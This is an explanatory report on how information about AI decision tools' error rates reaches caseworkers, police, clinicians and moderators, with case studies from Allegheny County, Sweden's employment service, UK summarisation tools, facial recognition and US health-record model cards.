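# What frontline users of AI tools are told about their limitations, and whether it matters

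## How information about a tool's limits reaches its users, and how its effect is measured

Many workers now see the output of an AI tool when they make decisions about individual cases. A child-protection caseworker reads a risk score next to a new referral. A police officer gets a list of possible matches for a face, a nurse gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, and a content moderator opens a post because a classifier flagged it. Increasingly, the output is prose, such as a summary of a case file or a draft report. The tool's frontline users are the workers who decide the case but neither built nor bought the tool.

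Every such tool makes mistakes, and how many depends on the setting. A model that reads X-rays well in one hospital may do worse in another with older machines and sicker patients. Validity is how well a tool's output matches what it should predict or describe, for the people and the place where it is used. Disclosure is any information about a tool's limits that somebody gives its user, such as a warning, an accuracy figure, a document, a confidence display or a training session.

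### From the developer to the worker

The developer, which trains and tests the model, is the first to learn about its errors. Often a different company, the vendor, builds a product on that model and sells it. The buyer, or deployer, is the hospital, police force, welfare agency or platform whose staff use the product. Someone in procurement or IT reads the vendor's documents. A manager or trainer turns some of this information into guidance, and a software designer puts some of it on the screen. The worker sees only those parts, usually while other cases are waiting.

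Information about a tool's limits can be lost at any stage before it reaches users, starting with the developer. Developers know what data they trained on and how their models did in internal tests, but much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Vendors also withhold information, or have none to pass on. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had filled in for US local governments. In 21 of them the vendor reported no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number for it. When vendors do report numbers, they tend to come from the vendor's own private test data. City employees explained in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) that this makes products hard to compare.

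A worker may know nothing about a tool's error rate because nobody measured it in that setting, because the vendor measured it but didn't disclose it, or because the agency has the figure in a contract file that caseworkers don't read. More training would help only in the last case.

The European Union's AI Act regulates this chain of information for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to supply instructions for use that include the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that may affect it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that lets those people understand its limitations and stay aware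 of the temptation to over-rely on it. None of the three articles expressly requires the deployer to give the worker the accuracy figures. According to Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployers' duties do not start until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices.

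### The forms that disclosure takes

The simplest form is a general warning, which applies to the tool as a whole and does not indicate which outputs are likely to be wrong. "AI can make mistakes" is a short example. The written caution that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires alongside risk scores in sentencing is longer and more specific. An accuracy figure shows how accurate the tool is overall, but not whether it is likely to be wrong in a particular case.

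A model card is a short structured document that sets out a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced the format, and US rules for health-record software later adopted the idea. The paper intended the cards for several kinds of reader, including developers, people with some knowledge of machine learning, and people affected by a model's output. It recommended reporting test results by group to reveal errors that fall mostly on some people. In practice, the cards developers write can be less informative. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Among the top 100 cards, about 89% of the filled-in "Limitations" sections contained disclaimers. Across filled-in sections generally, only 30% discussed limits of the data and 27% limits of the model. A card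 without those details may be little more than a longer version of a general warning.

Some tools show a confidence level with each output. This is case-level information, meaning that it indicates how likely the tool is to be wrong on a particular case, so it can help a worker choose where to check more carefully. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the tool is right. If a tool labels a hundred outputs "90% confident" and ninety are correct, the display is well calibrated. If only sixty are correct, the display will mislead workers, especially those who trust it most.

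Training can convey any of this information, from a slide with an accuracy figure to an afternoon of practice on cases the tool got wrong. European law has recently become less demanding about the results of training. Employers must still support their staff's "AI literacy", but since the 2026 amendments they need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level, according to *EU AI Act* (AI Campus, 2026).

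### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even a correct accuracy figure is easy to misread. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 referrals for a kind of harm that is present in 5% of them. It flags 80% of the harmful cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 of the 50 referrals that involve harm and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 that do not. Of the 135 flags the worker receives, 40 are correct, so the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 30%.

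A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 80% sensitive, 90% specific, or right in 89.5% of cases, but a worker who took any of these figures as the chance that a given flag is right would be badly wrong. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is the frequency of the harm among the people screened. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when the harm is rare, because a tool that never flagged anybody would be right in 95% of cases here. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people give the base rate too little weight, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how this habit interacts with a tool's own skew towards common or rare outcomes.

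The base rate also explains why a figure from one place may not hold in another. If an office where 20% of referrals involve harm uses the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool will produce 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so two flags in three will be right. Without the local base rate, a worker cannot use the vendor's figure to work out what share of flags will be right, however carefully the vendor measured it.

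A flag that is wrong 70% of the time still deserves attention. In the first office, a flagged referral is six times as likely as the average one to involve harm, and only ten of the 865 unflagged referrals do. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a case, but it does not establish that the case involves harm.

### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance is the degree to which a user's decisions follow the tool's output. Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong, under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. The literature does not use these terms entirely consistently. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses "over-reliance" to mean that a user follows more outputs overall than are correct. The case-by-case definitions above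 are more useful for judging disclosure, because a person can follow the right number of outputs and still follow the wrong ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and to discount contrary evidence or stop looking for it. It leads to errors of commission, when a worker adopts a wrong output without examining it, and errors of omission, when a worker misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Researchers can count errors of commission fairly directly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate to consult. After inaccurate AI advice, the experts replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure this happened no more often, but the resulting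 errors were larger. The experts still did better overall with the tool than without it. This was a small experiment on one task, but it suggests that a tool can cause automation bias and still be worth using.

People follow bad outputs for reasons besides ignorance of a tool's limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they held a more favourable view of AI. Information about a tool's limits might change that view, but it does not reduce the effort a correction takes.

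### Why less reliance is not better reliance

An invented example shows what disclosure has to achieve. A tool is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user, deciding alone, has a 65% chance of being right on any case, whether or not the tool is right on it. When users reject an output, they set it aside and decide alone.

| What the user does | Right outputs followed | Right decisions made alone | Total right |
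|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every output | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 25 outputs at random | 60 | about 16 | about 76 |
| Rejects 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and 10 of the 80 right ones | 70 | about 16 | about 86 |

The two users who reject outputs each follow the tool in 75 of 100 cases. A measure of how often they agree with it would show no difference between them, though one makes ten more correct decisions than the other. The user who rejects outputs at random relies less on wrong outputs, following 15 instead of 20, but also rejects 20 right ones.

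Users deciding alone are right 65% of the time on average, so rejecting outputs improves accuracy only if more than 35% of the rejected outputs are wrong. Only 20% of all outputs are wrong, so users need some ability to pick out the bad ones. For a user who cannot tell good outputs from bad, the expected share of right decisions is a × F + u × (1 − F), where a is the tool's accuracy, u is the user's own accuracy, and F is the share of outputs the user follows. As long as a is larger than u, such a user does best by following every output.

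Schoeffer and colleagues proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, where overriding the tool means choosing the opposite answer. If a tool is right 70% of the time and a user follows 70% of its outputs, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which outputs the user follows. A user who cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones can expect 58%. If the tool is right more than half the time, such a user cannot expect to do better than the tool alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides users' losses into those from following too many or too few outputs and those from following the wrong ones.

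This puts a general warning at a disadvantage. If it only makes people warier, it moves them from the table's top row towards the middle one. It can still help by prompting them to use knowledge they already have, such as a detail in the file that the tool never received. An accuracy figure alone can help when the tool is less accurate than its user. If the tool had been right on only 55 cases, the user would have done better to ignore it, and the figure would have been enough to justify doing so. Case-level information can move people to the bottom row most directly, provided that it is accurate and they act on it.

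### Measuring the effect

To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher needs to know the correct answer, the tool's answer, and what the user would have decided without the tool. The usual method is a two-step experiment in which participants decide, see the tool's output, and may then revise their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this method. Reliance can be inferred only when the participant and the tool initially disagree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out. If the participant was right and the tool wrong, switching is over-reliance and holding firm is correct. If the participant was wrong and the tool right, switching is correct and holding firm is under-reliance.

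For numerical judgements, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the tool's estimate divided by the gap between that estimate and the person's first one. A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure does not show whether the change was justified.

Cruder measures are common and can mislead. The rates at which people agree with the tool or switch to its answer do not show whether they were right to follow it. Trust questionnaires measure attitudes, which may not determine what people do. Final accuracy is closer to what matters, but Schoeffer and colleagues warn that it can rise simply because people follow a good tool more often, without getting better at catching its errors.

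The two-step method has weaknesses. In many jobs workers see the score before they have formed any view, and committing to a first answer may itself make people cling to it. A bigger worry is that in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, not professionals deciding the kind of cases they handle every day. Studies in real workplaces avoid that problem, but the correct answer is often unknown. An agency can count how often its caseworkers override a score, but it may never learn what would have happened to a family that they decided not to visit.

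When a workplace gives its staff an AI tool, what are they told about how often, and where, the tool is wrong? Does that information improve their decisions or only change them?

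## What caseworkers and police officers are told

### Child-protection scores in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, call screeners at the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A screener takes down the details of a report, searches the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate. For most reports, the screener must also run the tool, which uses more than 100 facts about each child, from earlier referrals to jail bookings, to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If a report concerns several children, the screener and the supervisor who makes the final decision see only the highest score. The top scores carry the label "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor may override that label.

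The score ranks children by the risk that a court will place them in foster care within two years of an investigation. The county considers this outcome reasonably independent of its own agency, since a judge decides placement and lawyers represent all the parties. But placement is not the same as maltreatment, and the score does not measure whether the current allegation is true.

The county has published a good deal about how well the tool works. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, puts the tool's accuracy at launch at 70%, measured by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later placed in care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%. An AUC of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of scores are right, and it doesn't show what share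 of children with high scores are later placed in care. The county had earlier published a higher figure, which it corrected because of a flaw in how the data had been split. An internal county report from 2019 put the AUC at 72%, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado.

Other figures in the county's document would help a screener more. In the historical data, courts placed about half of the highest-risk children in foster care within two years of an investigation, compared with about 1% in the lowest-risk cases. So about half of the children with top scores were not placed, although some of them may have come to harm anyway. The document also explains that the score may leave out part of a person's history if the county's records hold that person under two identities, which a screener could look out for.

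The county also reports how scores differ by race. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children received a score in the high range, compared with 39% of white children. A screener would also need to know what happened to the children in each group afterwards to tell whether high scores are wrong more often for one group.

All of this is on a public website, but the evidence conflicts on how much of it the screeners knew. The county said it would train screeners to be aware of false positives, false negatives and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes). Hornby Zeller Associates, which the county hired to evaluate the launch, surveyed screeners about two months after the launch and again in February 2017. In the second survey, every respondent felt adequately prepared to use the tool, 94% said they understood what the score predicts and how it should inform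 their decisions, and 89% said they understood the data behind it. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Nearly three-quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong to them, and another 11% frequently did.

Five years after the tool's launch, however, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that most of the workers they studied knew very little about how it worked or what data it used, though many had used it for years. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, they spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. One screener asked the interviewer to explain the tool. The workers remembered a superficial training session, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score. Few could recall any authoritative account of which facts the model uses or how much weight it gives them. The screen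 did not explain this either; it showed only a number or a message about mandatory screening.

Several things could explain the gap. The survey asked people how well they understood the tool, and it is easier to answer that favourably than to answer a researcher's follow-up questions. The survey was also small. The county had only 23 screener positions in 2019, so each percentage represents a handful of people. Some screeners may also have missed the training that came with the tool's launch, since five of the nine whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had used the tool since they started the job. The interviews are better evidence of what screeners knew in practice, but 13 people's memories cannot establish exactly what the training contained.

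Workers' ignorance of the model was partly deliberate. Kawakami and colleagues report that the people who designed and ran the tool told workers little about the model because they feared workers would adjust its inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners in Allegheny tried to work it out anyway. They guessed scores in advance, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. The Colorado county described in *Better Together?* also keeps some details of its model secret. Under an agreement with the tool's designers, the variables selected for the final model are not disclosed, although the full list of candidates is public.

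The fear of gaming is a reason to withhold the model's variables and weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold its error figures. Nobody can raise or lower a score by knowing that half of the highest-risk children were not placed in care.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical glitch had caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs as referrals came in. As a result, some of the scores screeners saw were not what the model should have produced. Until the county found the glitch, even screeners who knew the published accuracy figures would not have known this, because those figures described the model as the researchers had tested it. Screeners can now report scores that look wrong, and the county's child welfare leaders review monthly reports on the tool's performance.

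The county has since changed the tool, but it is unclear whether screeners' training has changed to match. A second version replaced the first in late 2018. It dropped a separate prediction of whether a family would be referred again and took account of the type of allegation, which workers had asked for. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as one part of a holistic consideration of risk, which screeners always have the discretion to weigh. A later county summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, calls it critical to communicate the models' complexities clearly "to all stakeholders".

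### Recommendations in the Swedish employment service

Caseworkers in Allegheny County see a number and have a great deal of discretion. Those at Sweden's Public Employment Service see a recommendation with some reasons for it, and are told to follow it.

In 2020 the service launched Prepare and Match, a programme that gives jobseekers training or guidance from a provider of their choice. To decide who gets in, the service uses a neural network, a type of model whose inner workings are hard for anyone to interpret. It trained the network on 1.1 million jobseeker profiles collected over ten years. The network uses 26 kinds of information about a person, and data about their postal area, to estimate their chance of finding work within six months. A separate set of rules then combines this estimate with how long the person has been out of work, and places them in one of three groups: too near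 to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an analysis based on public documents and correspondence with the agency, the case management system shows the caseworker the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors behind it during the meeting with the jobseeker. By this account, the caseworker does not see the jobseeker's estimated chance of finding work, how close they came to falling into another group, or how often such recommendations are wrong.

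The list of factors is a poor guide to errors because it doesn't show caseworkers whether each factor raised or lowered the estimate. The analysis gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding a job. The system puts this person in the "too near" group because they have been out of work for such a short time. Their age lowered the estimate, which counted against that result, but age can still appear among the factors that "contributed" to it.

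The ranking may also be wrong. The time a person has been unemployed always comes first, even if it made little difference in their case. The agency ranks the other factors with LIME, which builds a much simpler model to imitate the neural network on similar cases, then measures how much each factor matters in the simpler model. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and its ranking of the most important factors often differs from those of other methods. In interviews for an earlier evaluation, caseworkers said they sometimes couldn't tell which factors had been decisive when the answer was no.

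A more basic limit is that the model estimates whether somebody will find work, not whether the programme would help them do so. The agency also sets the boundaries between the three groups, and sometimes adjusts them to suit its resources and enrolment targets. A person can therefore be refused a place because the agency has moved a boundary, even if the model's estimate is accurate. A caseworker would have to know this to judge whether "too far away" reflects the jobseeker's prospects or the agency's resources and targets.

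The agency clearly instructs caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases and not to edit the automatically written reasons that go to the jobseeker. To overrule a refusal, they must contact a special working group. The analysis mentions no error rate that caseworkers could cite to support such a request.

The agency's managers may have been unable to tell them much more. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (de Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson, 2024) found that the managers lacked a comprehensive technical understanding of the system, and that the neural network's opacity made it harder to interpret. Some of that difficulty comes from the choice of model. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five variables. If a jobseeker was not confident of finding work, the model gave an 83% risk of future unemployment regardless of the other four variables. A caseworker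 could see why the tool had flagged that person and ask whether the reason made sense.

Some of the missing information would be easy to supply even with the present model. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* suggests giving jobseekers a score from 0 to 10 for their need for support, along with the range that qualifies for the programme. If the range were 3 to 7, a caseworker who saw the same numbers could tell a borderline refusal, such as 7.1, from a clear one, such as 10. The caseworker would then know where a small error could change the outcome, though not how accurate the score is.

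### AI summaries in UK safeguarding and social care

British caseworkers are starting to use AI tools that write summaries. Errors in summaries are harder to count than errors in risk scores, which can be compared with what happened later. A summary can contain a false statement, draw a conclusion that the evidence does not support, or leave out an important page.

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who are legally barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people to it, and a caseworker in its triage team looks at each referral first. In October 2026 the DBS published an official record of a tool that summarises the evidence for these caseworkers. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. When a caseworker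 first opens a referral submitted through the online portal, the system attaches a summary that cites the source document for each point. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision themselves.

The record identifies two relevant risks: the summary may contain inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions, and caseworkers may rely on it too much. As safeguards against over-reliance, the DBS lists training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. It evidently means to warn its staff about the tool, but the quoted passages do not describe what the training or guidance contains.

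Illingworth objects that these measures amount to telling overly trusting users to trust the machine less. That is somewhat unfair to the requirement to read the source material, which is a rule about how to work and would catch many errors if everybody followed it. Whether caseworkers follow it will depend on how much time they have. About 16 of them handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day. If they read every file in full, errors in the summary can do little damage, but the summary no longer saves them much time.

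The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases, but it has published no accuracy figure. Even a tool that made no serious errors in 140 randomly chosen cases could plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 2%. At 1,200 referrals a month, that would be about 25 cases with serious errors each month.

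The automated checks would also have trouble finding some errors. The system retrieves passages from the referral and then summarizes them. The checks test whether the summary follows from those passages but, as Illingworth points out, not whether the system retrieved the right ones. If the system misses a page that describes an earlier complaint, the summary can leave out the complaint even though it is faithful to the retrieved passages and every citation leads to the correct document. A warning that summaries "may contain inaccuracies" would not direct a caseworker to this problem. An instruction to look for documents that the summary never cites would be more useful.

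The Home Office has a failure rate for the AI tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims, a kind of figure that the DBS has not published. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed. A failed summary need not lead to a wrong asylum decision, since the error may not affect the outcome and the official can go back to the transcript. But for a worker deciding how carefully to check, "more than one in five failed" is much more informative than "check the summary". The Home Office published an evaluation of its pilot, but not the results of its sampling or the form that its checkers used to mark summaries.

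The tools common in local social work are more general, and transcribe a conversation with a family, summarise case notes or draft an assessment. On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. It is the government's first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory, so it does not itself create legal duties. It is aimed mainly at local authorities and comes with a short guide for practitioners.

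The publicity for the guidance was much more specific about the tools' benefits than about their errors. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut social workers' administrative time by 63%, and that writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours. Hey Geraldine, an assistant that staff at Peterborough council built on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time. The announcement does not report how many of the Swindon write-ups contained mistakes, how many of Hey Geraldine's answers were wrong, or whether the time savings account for the time staff spent checking. These figures alone would give a social worker a good reason to use the tools but would not help them judge how closely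 to check the output.

Much therefore depends on the employer and on professional training. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, a report from the regulator Social Work England, found that employers differ, and that some advocate using generative AI and provide guidance on it. On training, Blackmore (2026) reports in slides for the regulator that 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice. According to the same slides, social workers are responsible for the accuracy of their case records and for how they use AI, so many are responsible for a tool's mistakes without having been taught what mistakes to expect.

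The people who supply and buy the tools know that there are problems. In July and August 2026, SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) gathered the views of technology suppliers, care organisations and councils for a government-funded project. These groups saw clear opportunities for AI to reduce paperwork, but they consistently raised concerns about consent, people's mental capacity and what the tools infer. These concerns could help a council decide which kinds of risk to teach, but a social worker would not learn from them how often their transcription tool makes mistakes.

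### Facial recognition matches

Police facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of possible matches. In the United States, the list often comes with a standard notice that a match is an "investigative lead only". In the terms used earlier, this is a general warning combined with a rule about how officers may use the match. It does not include how often the person at the top of the list is the wrong one.

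Detroit police had such a notice when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. The state police report naming him as a possible match carried a warning that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest. Detectives sought confirmation from a security contractor, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs but had seen only the surveillance video. An officer can follow the notice fully and still add very little evidence, because someone the software selected for resembling the suspect will usually also look like the suspect to a human.

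The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that such failures went well beyond one city. It examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules, which shows that many officers either did not know the rule or did not follow it. The newspaper could study only departments with detailed records, so it could not establish how common the practice is nationally.

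In the UK, the National Physical Laboratory measured error rates by ethnic group for the software that police use to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office published results in December 2025. In searches for people who were not in the database, the software at one setting returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold for a match, but reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. It is much less clear what police leaders told the officers who review the matches.

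### Where the error figures stop

In most of these agencies, somebody has tested the tool, and the results have gone to managers, evaluators or a public website. Workers are mostly given instructions instead, such as to use their discretion, follow the recommendation, check the sources or treat a match as a lead. Instructions are easier to write than error rates and do not go out of date when the software changes, but they do little to help a worker decide whether a particular output deserves another half hour of checking.

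Information about a tool's limitations fails to reach staff for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Allegheny County had the figures and could have shown them beside the score, such as the share of children with that score who were later placed in care. The Swedish managers would first have needed to understand their own system better. The DBS would need to test its summaries on more cases, and to count omissions as well as false statements. A deploying agency may sometimes be unable to find out enough by itself. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that organisations that deploy AI often have fewer resources than the companies that develop it, and are not in the best position to identify its risks.

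There is much less evidence about what workers know than about the tools. In Allegheny, researchers sat beside the screeners and asked them what they knew. For the DBS and English councils, the evidence comes largely from official documents and surveys of the profession. These can show what an agency intended to tell its staff, or that universities taught them nothing, but not what a caseworker remembers when busy with cases.

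## What clinicians and content moderators are told

### Model cards in US health records

For two years, US rules have required certified health record software that contains a predictive tool to also contain a written account of the tool's limits. Caseworkers and police officers mostly lack such an account. The requirement comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

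ONC introduced the requirement in its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024. From 1 January 2025, certified software had to support 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, which together make up a model card. *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), an ONC leaflet for clinicians, gives examples of the tools covered, including those that predict sepsis, hospital readmission or missed appointments, as well as language models that write clinical notes. Alerts that apply a fixed clinical rule needed only 13 attributes.

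The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups. For some of them, the software could indicate that no information was available.

| Group | Main contents | Could the information be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer, funder, what the output means | No |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs or replaces a clinician's judgement | No |
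| Cautions | Situations and patients to avoid; known risks and limits | No |
| Development data | Whom the training data included and excluded; use of race, sex, age and similar inputs; relevance to the intended setting | No |
| Fairness process | Steps taken to make outputs fair and reduce bias | No |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, where and how | Yes |
| Measured performance | Validity and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data; effects on patients | Only for outside data and effects on patients |
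| Monitoring | How the developer tracks validity and fairness; results in local data | Only for local results |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Yes |

The software could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including those a hospital would most want to see. A developer could report how well its tool did on data from the same source as the training data, leave blank how well it did on any other data, and still comply in full. Hospitals had reason to want the missing results, since Epic, a large records company, had overhauled its popular sepsis model in 2022 after criticism of its faulty alarms. ONC sensibly told clinicians to treat a blank as a signal about the tool's quality, but a nurse who has to respond to an alert can't do much with that advice.

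The list also leaves out the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, which is the figure that would help that nurse most. It includes "validity" without specifying a measure, so a developer could give an AUC instead.

The records company had to fill in the card only for tools it supplied. If a hospital built a tool or bought one from another firm, the records company's software still had to provide the fields, but the company did not have to complete them. Certified software also had to let clinicians give feedback on rule-based alerts, in a form the hospital could export and analyse, but the regulation did not require this for predictive tools.

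### Who could open the cards

The regulation required the software to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the source attributes. ONC's leaflet called who gets access, where and when a "customer-level decision", so each hospital decided for itself. The leaflet urged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" It also said that reading them was best practice but not required.

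A hospital could comply with the rule by opening the cards to a small committee and never mentioning them to the doctors and nurses who received the tool's alerts. It could also have put a link beside every alert. It is unknown how many hospitals did either. Some accounts of the requirement miss this flexibility. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), for example, says developers had to display the attributes to clinicians at the point of care.

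### Why ONC is removing the requirement

On 26 October 2026 ONC released another rule, HTI-5, which abolishes the model cards from 28 December. The rule also ends developers' duty to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools and to publish a summary of how they do so. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The government expects the whole package, not just the removal of the cards, to save $1.55 billion. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, presents the package as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give health providers more choice.

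ONC had explained its reasoning about the cards in the proposed version of the rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) in December 2025. One reason was political. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that ONC cited when it adopted the requirement, and a new order told agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI. ONC then gave four further reasons:

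- Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards during care. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but had since found no research showing that the cards improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.
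- Certified developers had to meet the requirement while other technology companies with similar products did not, and ONC lacked the legal power to treat them all alike.
- Developers said the requirement was burdensome and slowed innovation.

ONC gave similar reasons with the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), it concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The essay also reports that a large majority of the public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers had always been hospitals' governance, purchasing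 and safety teams.

### What low use can show

It is quite likely that few clinicians opened the cards, but the published evidence is weak. ONC's statement about clinicians' lack of time rests on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the software developers that had to produce the cards. The cards had then been required for less than four months. The EHR Association (2026) has since said it is pleased that ONC adopted a number of its recommendations. The developers have an interest in the outcome, but they also know their own software well and may be right about clinicians. In the proposed rule, however, ONC cites no count of how often anybody opened a card, though it cites usage counts for a different function, including 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled between old and new records.

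Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret. A clinician will read a card only if they have permission to open it, know it exists, can find it, and have a minute to spare. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 clinicians gives access to 20 of them. If all 20 read every card, the other 99% will still never have opened one. The low count would reflect the hospital's access policy and wouldn't show whether the other 1,980 would have found the cards useful. To find that out, a hospital would need to give everyone on some wards access to the cards, put a link or a one-line summary beside the alert, and compare what clinicians there read and decided with what happened elsewhere.

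Counting readers is an even poorer test if the commenters are right about who read the cards. A purchasing committee might open a card once, see that nobody had tested the tool on patients like its own, and refuse to buy it, which would affect every patient the tool would have scored.

ONC partly anticipated this reply. It had looked for public evidence that the cards led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test a tool on local data, both tasks for a governance team, and found none. But the cards had existed for only a year, and hospitals seldom publish accounts of software they rejected, so the absence of public examples is weak evidence too. On the available record, neither side has shown whether the cards improved hospitals' choices.

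The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the repeal in a letter, had better evidence that hospitals need such information. In August 2022 it began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. Many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally lacked insight into the vendor's model and reported that important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

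The letter cites a case in which knowing what a tool predicted would have mattered a great deal. Hospitals and insurers across the US used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, but care for Black patients with the same needs tended to cost less because they had less access to it. HTI-1 required developers to describe what a tool's output means. A committee that read "predicted cost" on the card for a tool meant to find the sickest patients would have had reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of illness.

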